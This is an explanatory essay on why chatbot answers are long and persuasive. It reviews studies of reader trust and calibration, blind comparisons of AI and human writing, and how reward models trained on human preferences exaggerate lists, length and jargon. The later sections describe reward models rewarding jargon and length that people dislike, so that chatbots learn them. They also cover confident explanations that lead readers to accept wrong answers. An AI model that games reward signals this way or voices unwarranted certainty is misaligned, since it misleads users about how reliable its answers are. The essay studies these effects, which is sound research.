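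A very short explanation may not contain enough reasoning to expose the contradiction, while a long one may hide it. But the study is too small to settle this. It had only seven wrong verdicts, two or three in each of the three length groups, and the groups' margins of error overlap. The verdicts also came from different problems, so some errors may have been easier to spot whatever the explanation's length. Explanations ranged from 42 to 150 words, so even the long ones were short by chatbot standards.

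*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that for each extra 100 words in an AI tutor's reply, the odds that the student showed understanding in the next message were about 20 percent lower, and the odds of renewed confusion were about 10 percent higher. But students showed more understanding after replies with concrete elaboration, even when the researchers controlled for length. The researchers didn't vary the length themselves, so the pattern may partly reflect very confused students getting longer replies. Still, the results suggest that a tutor who shortens a reply should keep the concrete parts.

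Software that controls only length can't distinguish padding from needed content. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) tested a method that makes a model more likely to stop early. The shortened answers often broke off mid-sentence, yet they still passed an automatic check for similarity to the full answers. A target of about 200 words for every answer was too tight for some broad questions and made some short answers longer.

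Cutting words alone can't resolve the complaint that chatbots say too little in too many words. Suppose someone's line count keeps coming out one short, and a chatbot warns that "results may vary with how your file is formatted". Shortening this to "results may vary" saves six words but still doesn't explain the error. A very dense answer might be "unterminated-tail undercount", which explains the error only to readers who can decode the phrase. The answer this person can use is longer than either: "The command counts line breaks, so it misses the last line if there is no line break after it."

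## Whether answers persuade by the wrong features

An answer that explains the missing last line is longer than the command alone, but the reader can check the explanation. Extra words can also make an answer more convincing without giving the reader anything to check. The charge is that fluency, length and an air of completeness make readers more confident in an answer without making it more likely to be right or usable.

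Persuading people isn't a fault when the answer is right. Someone who believes a correct explanation of their lease is better off than someone who doubts it. So the complaint depends on what happens when answers are wrong, and a survey of how convincing people find chatbots can't settle it.

### Confidence and correctness

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to read models' explanations of their answers and estimate the chance that each answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an early Google model, had answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as high school physics and world history, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

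The participants saw only the text, but the researchers could also work out how confident each model was. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It is 80 percent confident in five of its answers, four of which are right, and 40 percent confident in the other five, two of which are right. A reader finds all ten explanations equally convincing and gives every answer a 90 percent chance of being right.

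To measure calibration error, the researchers group answers that got similar confidence and calculate

Σ (nₖ / N) × |confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. The model's error in this example is 0, because its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups. The reader's error is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The calibration gap is the difference between the two, which is also 0.3.

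Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The reader scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Of the 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the model ranks the right one higher in 12 and ties in 10, so it scores 17/24, or about 0.71, which makes the discrimination gap about 0.21. A reader who gave every answer a 60 percent chance of being right would have no calibration error but wouldn't know which four answers were wrong.

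In the experiment, the models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. People who read the ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing. They also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions, but for trivia the calibration gap was only about 0.02.

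The overestimates depend partly on the choice of questions. The experiment included an unusual number of hard questions in order to cover every level of model confidence. The trivia model was right on 85 percent of a sample of 5,000 questions, but on only 63 percent of those in the experiment. Anyone who assumed from experience that the model was right 85 percent of the time would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the models' own probabilities separated the two much better on the same questions.

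### Length and stated certainty

To find out what readers were responding to, the researchers gave 179 of the participants explanations in nine versions. Each was long, short or a bare statement of the answer, and expressed high, medium or low confidence with phrases such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long versions, depending on the model, 24 to 34 for the short ones and 9 for the bare statements.

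The stated certainty strongly affected how much people trusted the answers, but they also trusted a long explanation more than a short one, and a short one more than a bare statement. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their scores for telling them apart averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference. Both scores are low partly because the researchers varied the stated certainty regardless of the model's actual confidence, but they did this equally at every length.

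One question was about what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, but explained briefly and confidently that velocity is "conserved in collisions". In fact, the carts' total momentum is conserved, not their velocity. A student who believed the explanation might well get another question about collisions wrong. The participants estimated only whether the answer was right, so the experiment couldn't detect that harm.

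Neither this experiment nor the smaller one by Friedman and colleagues, in which medium-length explanations seemed to work best, shows how a 600-word answer affects readers.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues suspect that the overconfident text comes partly from training on human preferences, which tend to favour longer explanations. Without changing the training, they tested rewording the explanations to match the model's confidence. With GPT-3.5, for example, the explanation would express low confidence when the model's confidence was 65 percent or less, medium confidence up to 75 percent, and high confidence above that.

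| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers of ordinary explanations | Readers of matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | Discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o (small) | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
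| GPT-4o (small) | Discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

The researchers went back to the judgments of the nine versions and kept those in which the wording happened to fit the rule, so nobody in the experiment used a system that worked this way. They also chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data, which overstates the benefit of the remedy. But for GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the result for ordinary explanations. Another 81 people gave similar results when the models rewrote their multiple-choice explanations to sound more or less sure.

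Knowing when to doubt the model did not help people answer the questions themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they didn't, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. The matched wording didn't improve their accuracy because they knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer. Outside an experiment, a reader who doubts an answer can look it up, so matched wording might help more there.

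The wording can only be as reliable as the model's confidence in the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied it, which worsened their calibration. The proposed fix is to put the answer in the user's message before asking the model how likely the answer is to be right.

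### Wrong answers that programmers liked

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow. They found incorrect information in 52 percent of its answers and redundant, irrelevant or unneeded text in 77 percent. They didn't check the human answers for unneeded text, so the 77 percent can't be compared with a human figure. On average, ChatGPT's answers were about a quarter longer than the human ones.

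Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones, without being told which was which. They preferred the human answer 65 percent of the time. They also failed to recognise wrong answers 39 percent of the time, although they could run the code and consult documentation. Seven of them said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had made them believe a wrong answer. Four liked its polite, well-structured language, and one said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something." Kabir and colleagues observed phrases such as "this will certainly fix it" in ChatGPT's answers, and more warnings about side effects in the human ones.

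When the programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77 percent of the time. But ChatGPT had given wrong answers to five of the eight questions in this part of the study, so if the programmers had ignored correctness, about 63 percent of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. They preferred ChatGPT only about 20 times in all, too few to distinguish 77 percent from 63. The error rate also reflects 2023 models, and models have since become far better at programming. The reasons the programmers gave for missing errors could still apply to a better model's rarer mistakes.

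Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured how much a wrong explanation can mislead people. They asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, using claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Readers of GPT-3.5's explanations were right 87 percent of the time when the explanation was right, but only 35 percent when it was wrong. People with no help were right on 49 percent of the claims that GPT-3.5 explained wrongly. Readers of Wikipedia passages were right on 54 percent of those claims and 79 percent of the others, but they took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for readers of the explanations.

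These figures give a rough idea of when relying on the explanations pays off. If the model is right with probability a, its readers are right with probability

0.87a + 0.35(1 − a),

and readers of the passages with probability

0.79a + 0.54(1 − a).

Readers of explanations and readers of passages would be right equally often if the model were right about 70 percent of the time. If the model were right 95 percent of the time, readers of explanations would be right about 84 percent of the time and readers of passages about 78 percent, assuming that people treated the better model's explanations in the same way. So explanations could mislead people whenever the model is wrong and still make them right more often overall than passages would.

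### Explanations that add nothing

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive language does more harm. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70 percent of the time. Three groups also saw explanations of similar length, which were neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

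The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy and no substantial effect on calibration (how well people's confidence in their own decisions matched their accuracy). People who saw a neutral explanation followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction, and much of the increase came when the prediction was wrong. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive slowed decisions and seemed to win over fewer people than the neutral ones, so plain, reasonable-sounding prose may be more persuasive than an obvious sales pitch.

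This is compatible with the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that wording can improve calibration. Their matched wording helped because it changed with the model's confidence, which gave readers some information about when to doubt. In the newer study, the explanations always argued for the prediction, and the tone the researchers chose was unrelated to how likely the prediction was to be right.

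*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as judges in place of human readers, so its results are not evidence about people. The models estimated the error in a forecast of a household's electricity use. They did this with no explanation, with a written explanation of the forecast, or with a placebo, which was an explanation of the forecast for a different week. On a five-point scale, their confidence averaged 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the placebo. Their accuracy hardly changed. The increases in confidence were small, and the one for the placebo fell just short of statistical significance.

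The explanations had a larger effect when the researchers put false figures for past consumption into the forecasting program. The judges recognised 30 percent of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without an explanation, but only 15 percent with one, because the explanations treated the false figures as if they made sense. Human readers might make the same mistake, but the researchers didn't test this.

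Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people with exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for them to solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 61 percent of the right ones and about 54 percent of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an argument for each answer accepted 75 percent of the right ones and about 58 percent of the wrong ones. The researchers conclude that explanations arguing for an answer are "persuasive but not informative", but acceptance rose by about 14 points for right answers and only 4 for wrong ones, which suggests the arguments were somewhat informative. With 25 people in each group, these differences are very uncertain.

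People who saw arguments for and against each answer accepted 68 percent of the right answers and about 47 percent of the wrong ones. Si and colleagues also tried two-sided explanations, which raised accuracy from 35 to 56 percent on the claims that the ordinary explanations got wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 percent on the others. A two-sided explanation usually takes more words, so a chatbot trained only to be brief might drop the part that helps readers notice a mistake.

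### What context does for a novice

Defenders of longer answers reply that beginners often need context to use an answer. Si and colleagues' experiment gives this some support. When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Readers couldn't have spotted this contradiction if ChatGPT had answered only "false".

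Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied newer models in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*. In the study, 162 people who reported medical training or experience answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an AI's analysis, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent. With GPT-5.1, people changed a wrong answer to the right one in 25.6 percent of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 2.4 percent.

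GPT-5.1 was right about 87 percent of the time. If its readers started near the study's average, they finished at about 69 percent, well below what they would have scored by copying its answers. So these readers trusted the model too little, which is the opposite of what the charge predicts. However, no group saw the model's answer without its analysis, so the improvement may have come mostly from the answer rather than the prose.

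The harmful changes were rare, but some show how an unnecessary remark can mislead readers as well as waste their time. One participant had the right answer for a patient who had earwax but could hear well. The analysis included a remark that the wax "may be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss", which the participant took as a clue and switched to a wrong answer.

Whether context helps a novice depends on what they can do with it. A novice who learns that `wc -l` counts line breaks can test this on a two-line file, but has nothing to test if told that the command is "robust and widely trusted".

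### Testing current models

The newest model in these experiments is GPT-5.1, from late 2025, and the best evidence on length comes from much older models. Current models get far more questions right, and their remaining mistakes are probably on harder questions, where readers are least able to notice them. Readers who have just seen fifty good answers in a row also have little reason to suspect the next one, and an experiment in which half the answers are wrong can't show how they behave.

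A better test would use current models' answers to questions that people really ask, with mistakes appearing as often as they normally do. It would vary length and stated certainty separately, and show one group only the answer. It would also include the compressed style of coding agents, since unexplained technical terms may impress readers as much as padding does. Comparing chatbots with people would show whether the problem is specific to chatbots. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) makes this comparison by pairing each decision-maker with either GPT-5 or another participant, who argues for a randomly chosen position.

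The test should measure what people manage to do as well as how confident they feel. For the line-counting question, researchers could give some people the long paragraph about `wc -l` and others the same paragraph with `wc -w`, which counts words. Other groups would get one of the two commands alone, or with a sentence about what it supposedly counts. Everyone would use their command on a real file, say how sure they were of the result, and have the chance to check it. If the charge is right, the long paragraph will make people more confident in either command than the shorter answers do, but no more of them will end up with the right number of lines.

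## What readers prefer when they do not know the source

Most people who complain about chatbot prose know or suspect that a machine wrote it. In a blind comparison, readers judge texts without being told who or what wrote them. If they still dislike the machine's text, prejudice against machines is a less likely explanation. Most blind tests so far have used fiction or poetry, so they are only indirect evidence of how readers judge chatbots' answers to questions.

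### The New York Times quiz

In March 2026 the New York Times published "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?", a quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson. It showed people five pairs of short passages, each pair with one by a well-known author and one by Claude Opus 4.5, and asked which they liked better. The blogger mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, quotes the Times as saying it had the AI "choose an existing piece of strong writing" and then write its own version in its own voice.

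More than 86,000 people took the quiz, and 54 percent preferred the AI passages, according to SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*. The size of the lead varied over time. On March 10, Ludditus' *I might not be human, after all* (2026) recorded shares for Claude averaging about 58 percent. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* later listed shares averaging about 51 percent.

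| Human passage | Claude's version | Share choosing Claude's |
|---|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy on war | A boy asks why a church has no roof | 50% |
| Ursula Le Guin on a wizard's power | Healers warn that remedies have a cost | 49% |
| Carl Sagan on science and spirituality | Our bodies contain matter from dying stars | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel on concealing the past | A man writes letters with several meanings | 44% |
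| Elizabeth Bishop on catching a fish | Two people bury an owl | 48% |

In these later figures, Claude's whole lead comes from the Sagan pair. It averages 48 percent on the other four. The 86,000 participants chose to take part, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about a third of a percentage point, does not apply. The average moved by six points as more people took part. With only five pairs, a different science passage could also have reversed the overall result.

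FlowingData (2026) objects that short, isolated passages don't need sustained coherence, and expects longer ones to favour human writers. The human passages also came from longer works, where the surrounding pages prepare the reader for them, while Claude wrote paragraphs for people to read on their own. Claude started from a finished passage, which gave it a theme and a tone. On the other hand, it was up against some of the most admired writers in English, and an ordinary magazine paragraph would have been easier to beat. mleddy points out that any reader of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of the passages immediately.

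Claude changed the subject in most of the pairs, which makes the choices hard to interpret. A commenter on *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* noticed that war and hunting had disappeared from its versions. Someone who chose the boy and the church over a speech about war may have preferred the subject rather than the prose.

The quiz also had no way to record that a reader disliked both passages. The blogger at Ludditus chose Claude's version all five times but found both versions artificial and pretentious. Choosing the human version every time, as Persico-Shammas reports doing in *LLM Creative Writing*, could be due to chance. If all 86,000 people had tossed coins, about 2,700 would have picked all five human passages.

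The Times told quiz takers that human writing often includes clunky phrases, and gave McCarthy's "As well ask men what they think of stone" as an example. Persico-Shammas replies that McCarthy wrote it that way on purpose, because that is how the character talks. Readers of a novel can learn something about a speaker from an odd phrase, but in a boiler manual it would only slow them down. So the same person could sensibly want McCarthy's prose in a novel and Claude's in a manual.

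### Poems, and guessing who wrote them

In an influential earlier test, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) ran two experiments with poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets. In one, people guessed whether a person or ChatGPT had written each poem, and in the other they rated how much they liked the poems (Davis 2024, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*). eWeek reports that the human poems were five each by ten well-known poets, and that the readers, who were not experts, rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Readers guessed the authorship correctly 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

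Porter and Machery suggest that readers found ChatGPT's simpler poems easier to understand and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. Davis calls ChatGPT's poetry incompetent and banal. He and the readers could both be right, since banal poems are often easy to follow. Being easy to follow matters much more in an explanation of a lease than in a poem, so if this preference carries over to explanations, it counts in the chatbots' favour.

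The newsletter writer Max Read has a different explanation in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* He thinks people first guess which text a person wrote and then prefer that one because they want to prefer human writing, so when they guess wrong, they choose the machine's text. Readers guessed right less often than chance, which he takes as a sign that they can tell the two styles apart but attribute them to the wrong authors. If so, they could barely tell the styles apart, because swapping every answer would have made them right only 53.4 percent of the time.

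The experiment by Sears and Skolnick Weisberg counts against this as a general explanation, because the AI stories got higher ratings even though every story was labeled. Those readers had little reason to guess the source, though some may have doubted the label. The experiment used only three stories by ChatGPT and three by people, according to *Study: AI-generated stories rated better quality than human-written ones*, a forum post that repeats press coverage. With so few stories, a different set of human ones might have done better.

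### Trained readers and everyone else

Readers with literary training are less likely than average readers to prefer AI writing. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists five earlier comparisons of AI and human writing. The AI won both comparisons judged by average readers, and roughly tied with writing students when other writing students judged. It lost to professional writers in both comparisons judged by literary experts. But these studies used different texts and models, so the readers' training may not be the only reason for the pattern.

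In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of creative writing programs and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. Then 28 readers with the same training as the human writers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

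On writing quality, the published results imply that the trained readers chose the AI excerpt about a quarter of the time and the general readers about 57 percent of the time. The paper describes six- to eightfold preferences for human text, which sound more extreme because it divides the odds of choosing one text by the odds of choosing the other. Someone who picks the AI excerpt one time in four has odds of 1 to 3 for the AI and 3 to 1 for the human, a ratio of 1/9. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also found a large gap between expert and lay readers, 38.7 percentage points when it counted the majority verdict on each comparison.

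The trained readers agreed with one another about writing quality more than the general readers did. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers. The general readers leaned towards the AI on average, but they had almost no shared view about which excerpts were better.

The trained readers' agreement doesn't make them right, because their similar educations may have given them similar tastes. Some of them had also written the human excerpts, though nobody judged their own. The trained readers may also have recognised the chatbot's house style, in which case their feelings about AI could have affected their choices, much as Max Read suspects. The more certain a detection program was that a machine had written an excerpt, the less often they chose it, while the general readers showed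 no such aversion. Features of the writing, mainly clichés, explained only about 16 percent of the link between the program's certainty and the trained readers' dislike. But the trained readers preferred machine writing after Chakrabarty and colleagues trained ChatGPT further on a single author's books.

Whose judgment should count depends on what the text is for. Most novels are for general readers, who can judge for themselves whether they enjoyed one. But readers of an explanation may be unable to see what is wrong with it. A student who liked GPT-3.5's account of the colliding carts would have needed a physicist to find the mistake. An expert's objection to a mistake like that should carry more weight than an objection to an overused image.

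### Editors who mark the same faults

Experts don't always agree with each other, as Shaib and colleagues found when they tried to measure slop. They sorted 19 definitions of the word into seven categories. Eleven of the definitions came from people who already knew this sense of the word.

| Theme | Category | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the information | Density | Many words with little content |
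| | Relevance | Material that doesn't serve the question or subject |
| Quality of the information | Factuality | False or misleading claims |
| | Bias | A one-sided view, or no point of view where the text needs one |
| Style | Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns |
| | Coherence | Poor organisation |
| | Tone | Wordy, unnatural or unsuitable language |

The three copy-editors, each with at least 15 years of experience, looked for these faults in the search answers and the news articles, some of which people had written. They first judged whether each text as a whole was slop, then marked the faulty passages and categorized them. To measure agreement, the researchers gave all three the same 45 articles and 10 answers.

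One article described a "secret" code printed just beneath the sell-by date, and later told readers to find the secret code near the sell-by date. All three editors marked the repetition.

The overlap scores of 0.64 to 0.80 probably overstate how often editors spotted the same fault. The published scoring method gives a pair of editors a perfect 1 wherever neither marked anything, which may help explain why the two editors who marked the fewest passages had the highest overlap. The editors had also met to discuss what to mark. The scores don't measure whether editors gave the same reason for a mark, and agreement on whether a text had a fault of tone, for example, was barely better than chance (kappa 0.01).

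On whether a whole text was slop, the editors' kappas were −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. On average, they called 36 percent of the texts slop. Two editors who each used the label that often, but at random, would agree on

0.36² + 0.64² ≈ 0.54,

or 54 percent of the texts. Kappa is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so a kappa of 0.11 means that the best pair agreed on about 59 percent, and −0.12 means that the worst pair agreed on about 48 percent.

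Shaib and colleagues warn that kappa can look low when few texts get the label. But 36 percent of the texts got it, which puts chance agreement only slightly above the 50 percent that an even split would give, so this can't explain much. A bigger problem is that the editors shared only 55 texts, which gives each kappa a margin of error of roughly 0.3 in either direction. For news articles alone, the best pair reached 0.29. The editors agreed at most modestly about slop.

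Problems with relevance, density and tone best predicted whether editors called a text slop. In the news articles, coherence and bias also mattered, while in the search answers the strongest predictors were factual errors and poor structure. This makes sense because a search answer of about 55 words has little room for padding, and the searcher mainly wants the right fact. Texts with more marked passages were also more likely to be called slop. This may be partly because the instructions told editors to mark passages if they had called the text slop.

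The editors also seem to have weighed the faults differently. In the news articles, one editor's verdicts were related to density, relevance, factual errors and bias. For another, only density reliably predicted the verdict, and for the third nothing did.

This gives some support to both sides. More than one editor can see that an article repeats itself, which is hard to dismiss as taste. How many such faults make an article slop seems to depend much more on the editor, but disagreement about that doesn't mean the faults aren't real. Telling a writer "you have already told the reader about the code" is also much more useful than saying "this is slop", because it identifies something to fix.

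Language models were far more lenient than the editors. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini each labeled between 3 and 8 percent of the texts slop, while the editors labeled about 34 percent. The models' agreement with the editors was close to chance, but so was the editors' agreement with one another. The models' leniency is therefore a clearer reason than their low agreement to be wary of using them to screen out slop.

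### What a single choice leaves out

People who took the Times quiz read five paragraphs by Claude, while someone who uses a chatbot at work may read hundreds in a week. Suppose 60 percent of readers like a comparison with starlight the first time they see it. Text containing one will win most blind tests, and a company that relied on those results might include one in every answer. By the twentieth answer the same readers may be sick of it, but the tests wouldn't show this because they record only which of two texts a reader prefers at that moment.

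Preferences can also change as readers learn what machine writing looks like. Read points out that people on social networks are now suspicious of dashes and "not X but Y", though a few years ago they would probably have associated both with good prose. He expects readers to start preferring clumsier writing in some contexts if it seems more human. If he is right, readers could judge the same five pairs differently in a few years.

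Readers' preference for one passage over another also doesn't show whether either is useful. Nobody had to use the paragraph about the owl for anything. Many people might say that a friendly paragraph recommending the wrong command reads better than the right command alone. The programmers in the study by Kabir and colleagues compared practical answers without knowing the source and mostly preferred the human ones, though they also liked some of ChatGPT's wrong answers.

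Read also notes that the Times quiz closely resembles the paired comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Chatbots have had a lot of training for this kind of contest, so it isn't surprising that Claude did well. The same training could also explain how a habit that readers like in one answer ends up in thousands.

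## How training on human preferences produces a house style

Suppose a chatbot company's raters compare two answers about the benefits of exercise. Both contain the same facts, but one is a numbered list and the other is a paragraph. If the raters pick the list about two times in three, the formulas behind the training can lead a chatbot trained on their choices to write lists nearly every time, rather than two times in three.

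### From a mild taste to a habit

To train a reward model, a company has to turn choices into scores. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for comparisons of this kind. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the chance that a rater picks A is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

The probability that a rater picks A depends only on the gap between the scores, and equal scores give 50 percent. The gap can also be calculated from the probability, because it equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A.

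Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, counted the choices in 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers was a list, people had picked the list 65.5 percent of the time. That corresponds to a gap of

log(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64.

Each record includes the rater's choice between answers but not the reason for it. The training program calculates the probability that the reward model's scores gave to the chosen answer, and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 90 percent gives a penalty of 0.11, and a probability of 10 percent gives 2.3. The program then adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty.

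Next, the company trains the chatbot to get the highest possible value of

average reward − β × drift.

Drift is a measure of how far the chatbot's answers have moved from those of the model it started as. (It is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the answers the chatbot now gives, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence.) The number β sets how costly drift is. Without this penalty, training could lead the chatbot into strange text that happens to score well. For any question, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

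starting probability × exp(reward / β).

If lists and paragraphs differ only in format, this simplifies to

odds of a list after = odds of a list before × exp(gap / β).

Clark and colleagues' formula for a length penalty is the same relation, with saved tokens in place of a preference for lists. Each extra list adds the same 0.64 of reward, while each further step away from the starting odds is penalized more than the last. The added reward equals the added penalty when the log-odds have risen by 0.64/β.

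If β is 0.2, for example, the multiplier is exp(0.64/0.2), or about 25, and a chatbot that started with an even split between lists and paragraphs ends with about 96% lists. The table gives the final share of lists for other values of β.

| β | Starting at 50% lists | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 29% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 73% | 20% |

When β is 1 and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either kind of answer, training reproduces the raters' split exactly, so training on preferences doesn't have to exaggerate them. The exaggeration comes from lowering β, which weakens the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Companies have good reason to lower it, because the same penalty also holds back improvements in accuracy and in following instructions. A single β can't allow large changes in accuracy while limiting changes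 in format.

The example assumes that the reward model has learned the gap correctly and that training reaches its ideal end point, which real training seldom does. A β of 0.2 also means little without the scale of the rewards. The most doubtful assumption is that the gap is the same for every question. Suppose raters pick the list 90 percent of the time for recipes but only 41 percent of the time for advice on comforting a grieving friend. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the average is still 65.5 percent. If the reward model had learned both preferences, the chatbot would put nearly every recipe in a list, but only 14 percent of its advice about grief. The figure for grief would reach 96 percent only if the reward model had learned a single preference for lists on all questions. When a chatbot has the same habits on every subject, one possible reason is that its reward model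 did not learn differences like these.

The 65.5 percent figure can also hide disagreement between raters. If about two-thirds of them always want lists and the rest never do, the Bradley-Terry model fits the same gap as it would if everyone mildly preferred lists. The raters who never want lists then get them 96 percent of the time.

### When the reward model exaggerates

The 96 to 4 split is based on a reward model that measures the raters' taste perfectly. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how well real reward models do, using five features that people complain about in chatbot prose: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add one feature, then rewrite them again to remove it, so that both versions in each pair were GPT-4o rewrites. In their example about exercise, the plain version contained the phrase "helps maintain healthy blood pressure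 and body weight", and the jargon version began "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Four reward models, all trained on the collection that included the choices about lists, scored the same pairs. On average, their scores went against the majority's choice on 39.4 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1 percent of the time, while people preferred it 33.7 percent of the time. They scored the version with more jargon higher 47.5 percent of the time, while people preferred it 20.9 percent of the time. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

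Lists were the exception, because people preferred them about as often as the reward models did, roughly nine times in ten. Chatbots may therefore use lists because people like them, at least when they see a single answer to a short question, but the jargon and vagueness come partly from the reward model's mistakes.

The results for jargon suggest how such a mistake arises. In the original training data, when only one answer contained jargon, people picked it 54.4 percent of the time. They rejected jargon far more often when it was the only difference between the answers. In ordinary answers, technical terms often come from a writer who knows the subject, so people may prefer an answer that has them because of its content. A reward model trained on those choices can learn to reward the terms themselves, even when the knowledge is missing. Since producing the terms is easier than learning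 the subject, the chatbot then learns to produce them.

The 39.4 percent figure probably overstates the reward models' errors, because the human verdicts were also unreliable. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored a unanimous verdict as full agreement and a two-to-one verdict as two-thirds. By that measure, agreement about length was 71.9 percent, while three people tossing coins would average 75, or slightly less if they could declare a tie, as the raters could. A majority of three is a poor standard for any one pair, though noise is less likely to explain why people preferred the longer version only a third of the time overall. The rewriting also changed more than length. In the researchers' example of a lengthened answer, "strengthens muscles" becomes "muscular fortification through resistance training", which many people would dislike in an answer of any length.

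To repair the reward models, the researchers started with pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature. They added the feature to the losing answer, still labeled it the loser, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by about 23 and 17 points. For length it fell by 3 points, well within the margin of error, and for lists and flattery it rose by about 4 or 5. The rise for lists was to be expected, because the new examples taught the models that a list always loses, while people usually liked lists. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with the repaired models, so the effect on a chatbot's prose is unknown.

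### How length became a habit

Length was the first of these habits that researchers studied closely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a small Llama model with RLHF on three sets of preferences. With one set, which covered general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

To find out how much of the improvement in reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the model before and after training within each band. Improvement within bands accounted for only 2 percent of the gain in reward on general questions, 27 percent on conversations and 53 percent on technical questions. The rest came from answers getting longer.

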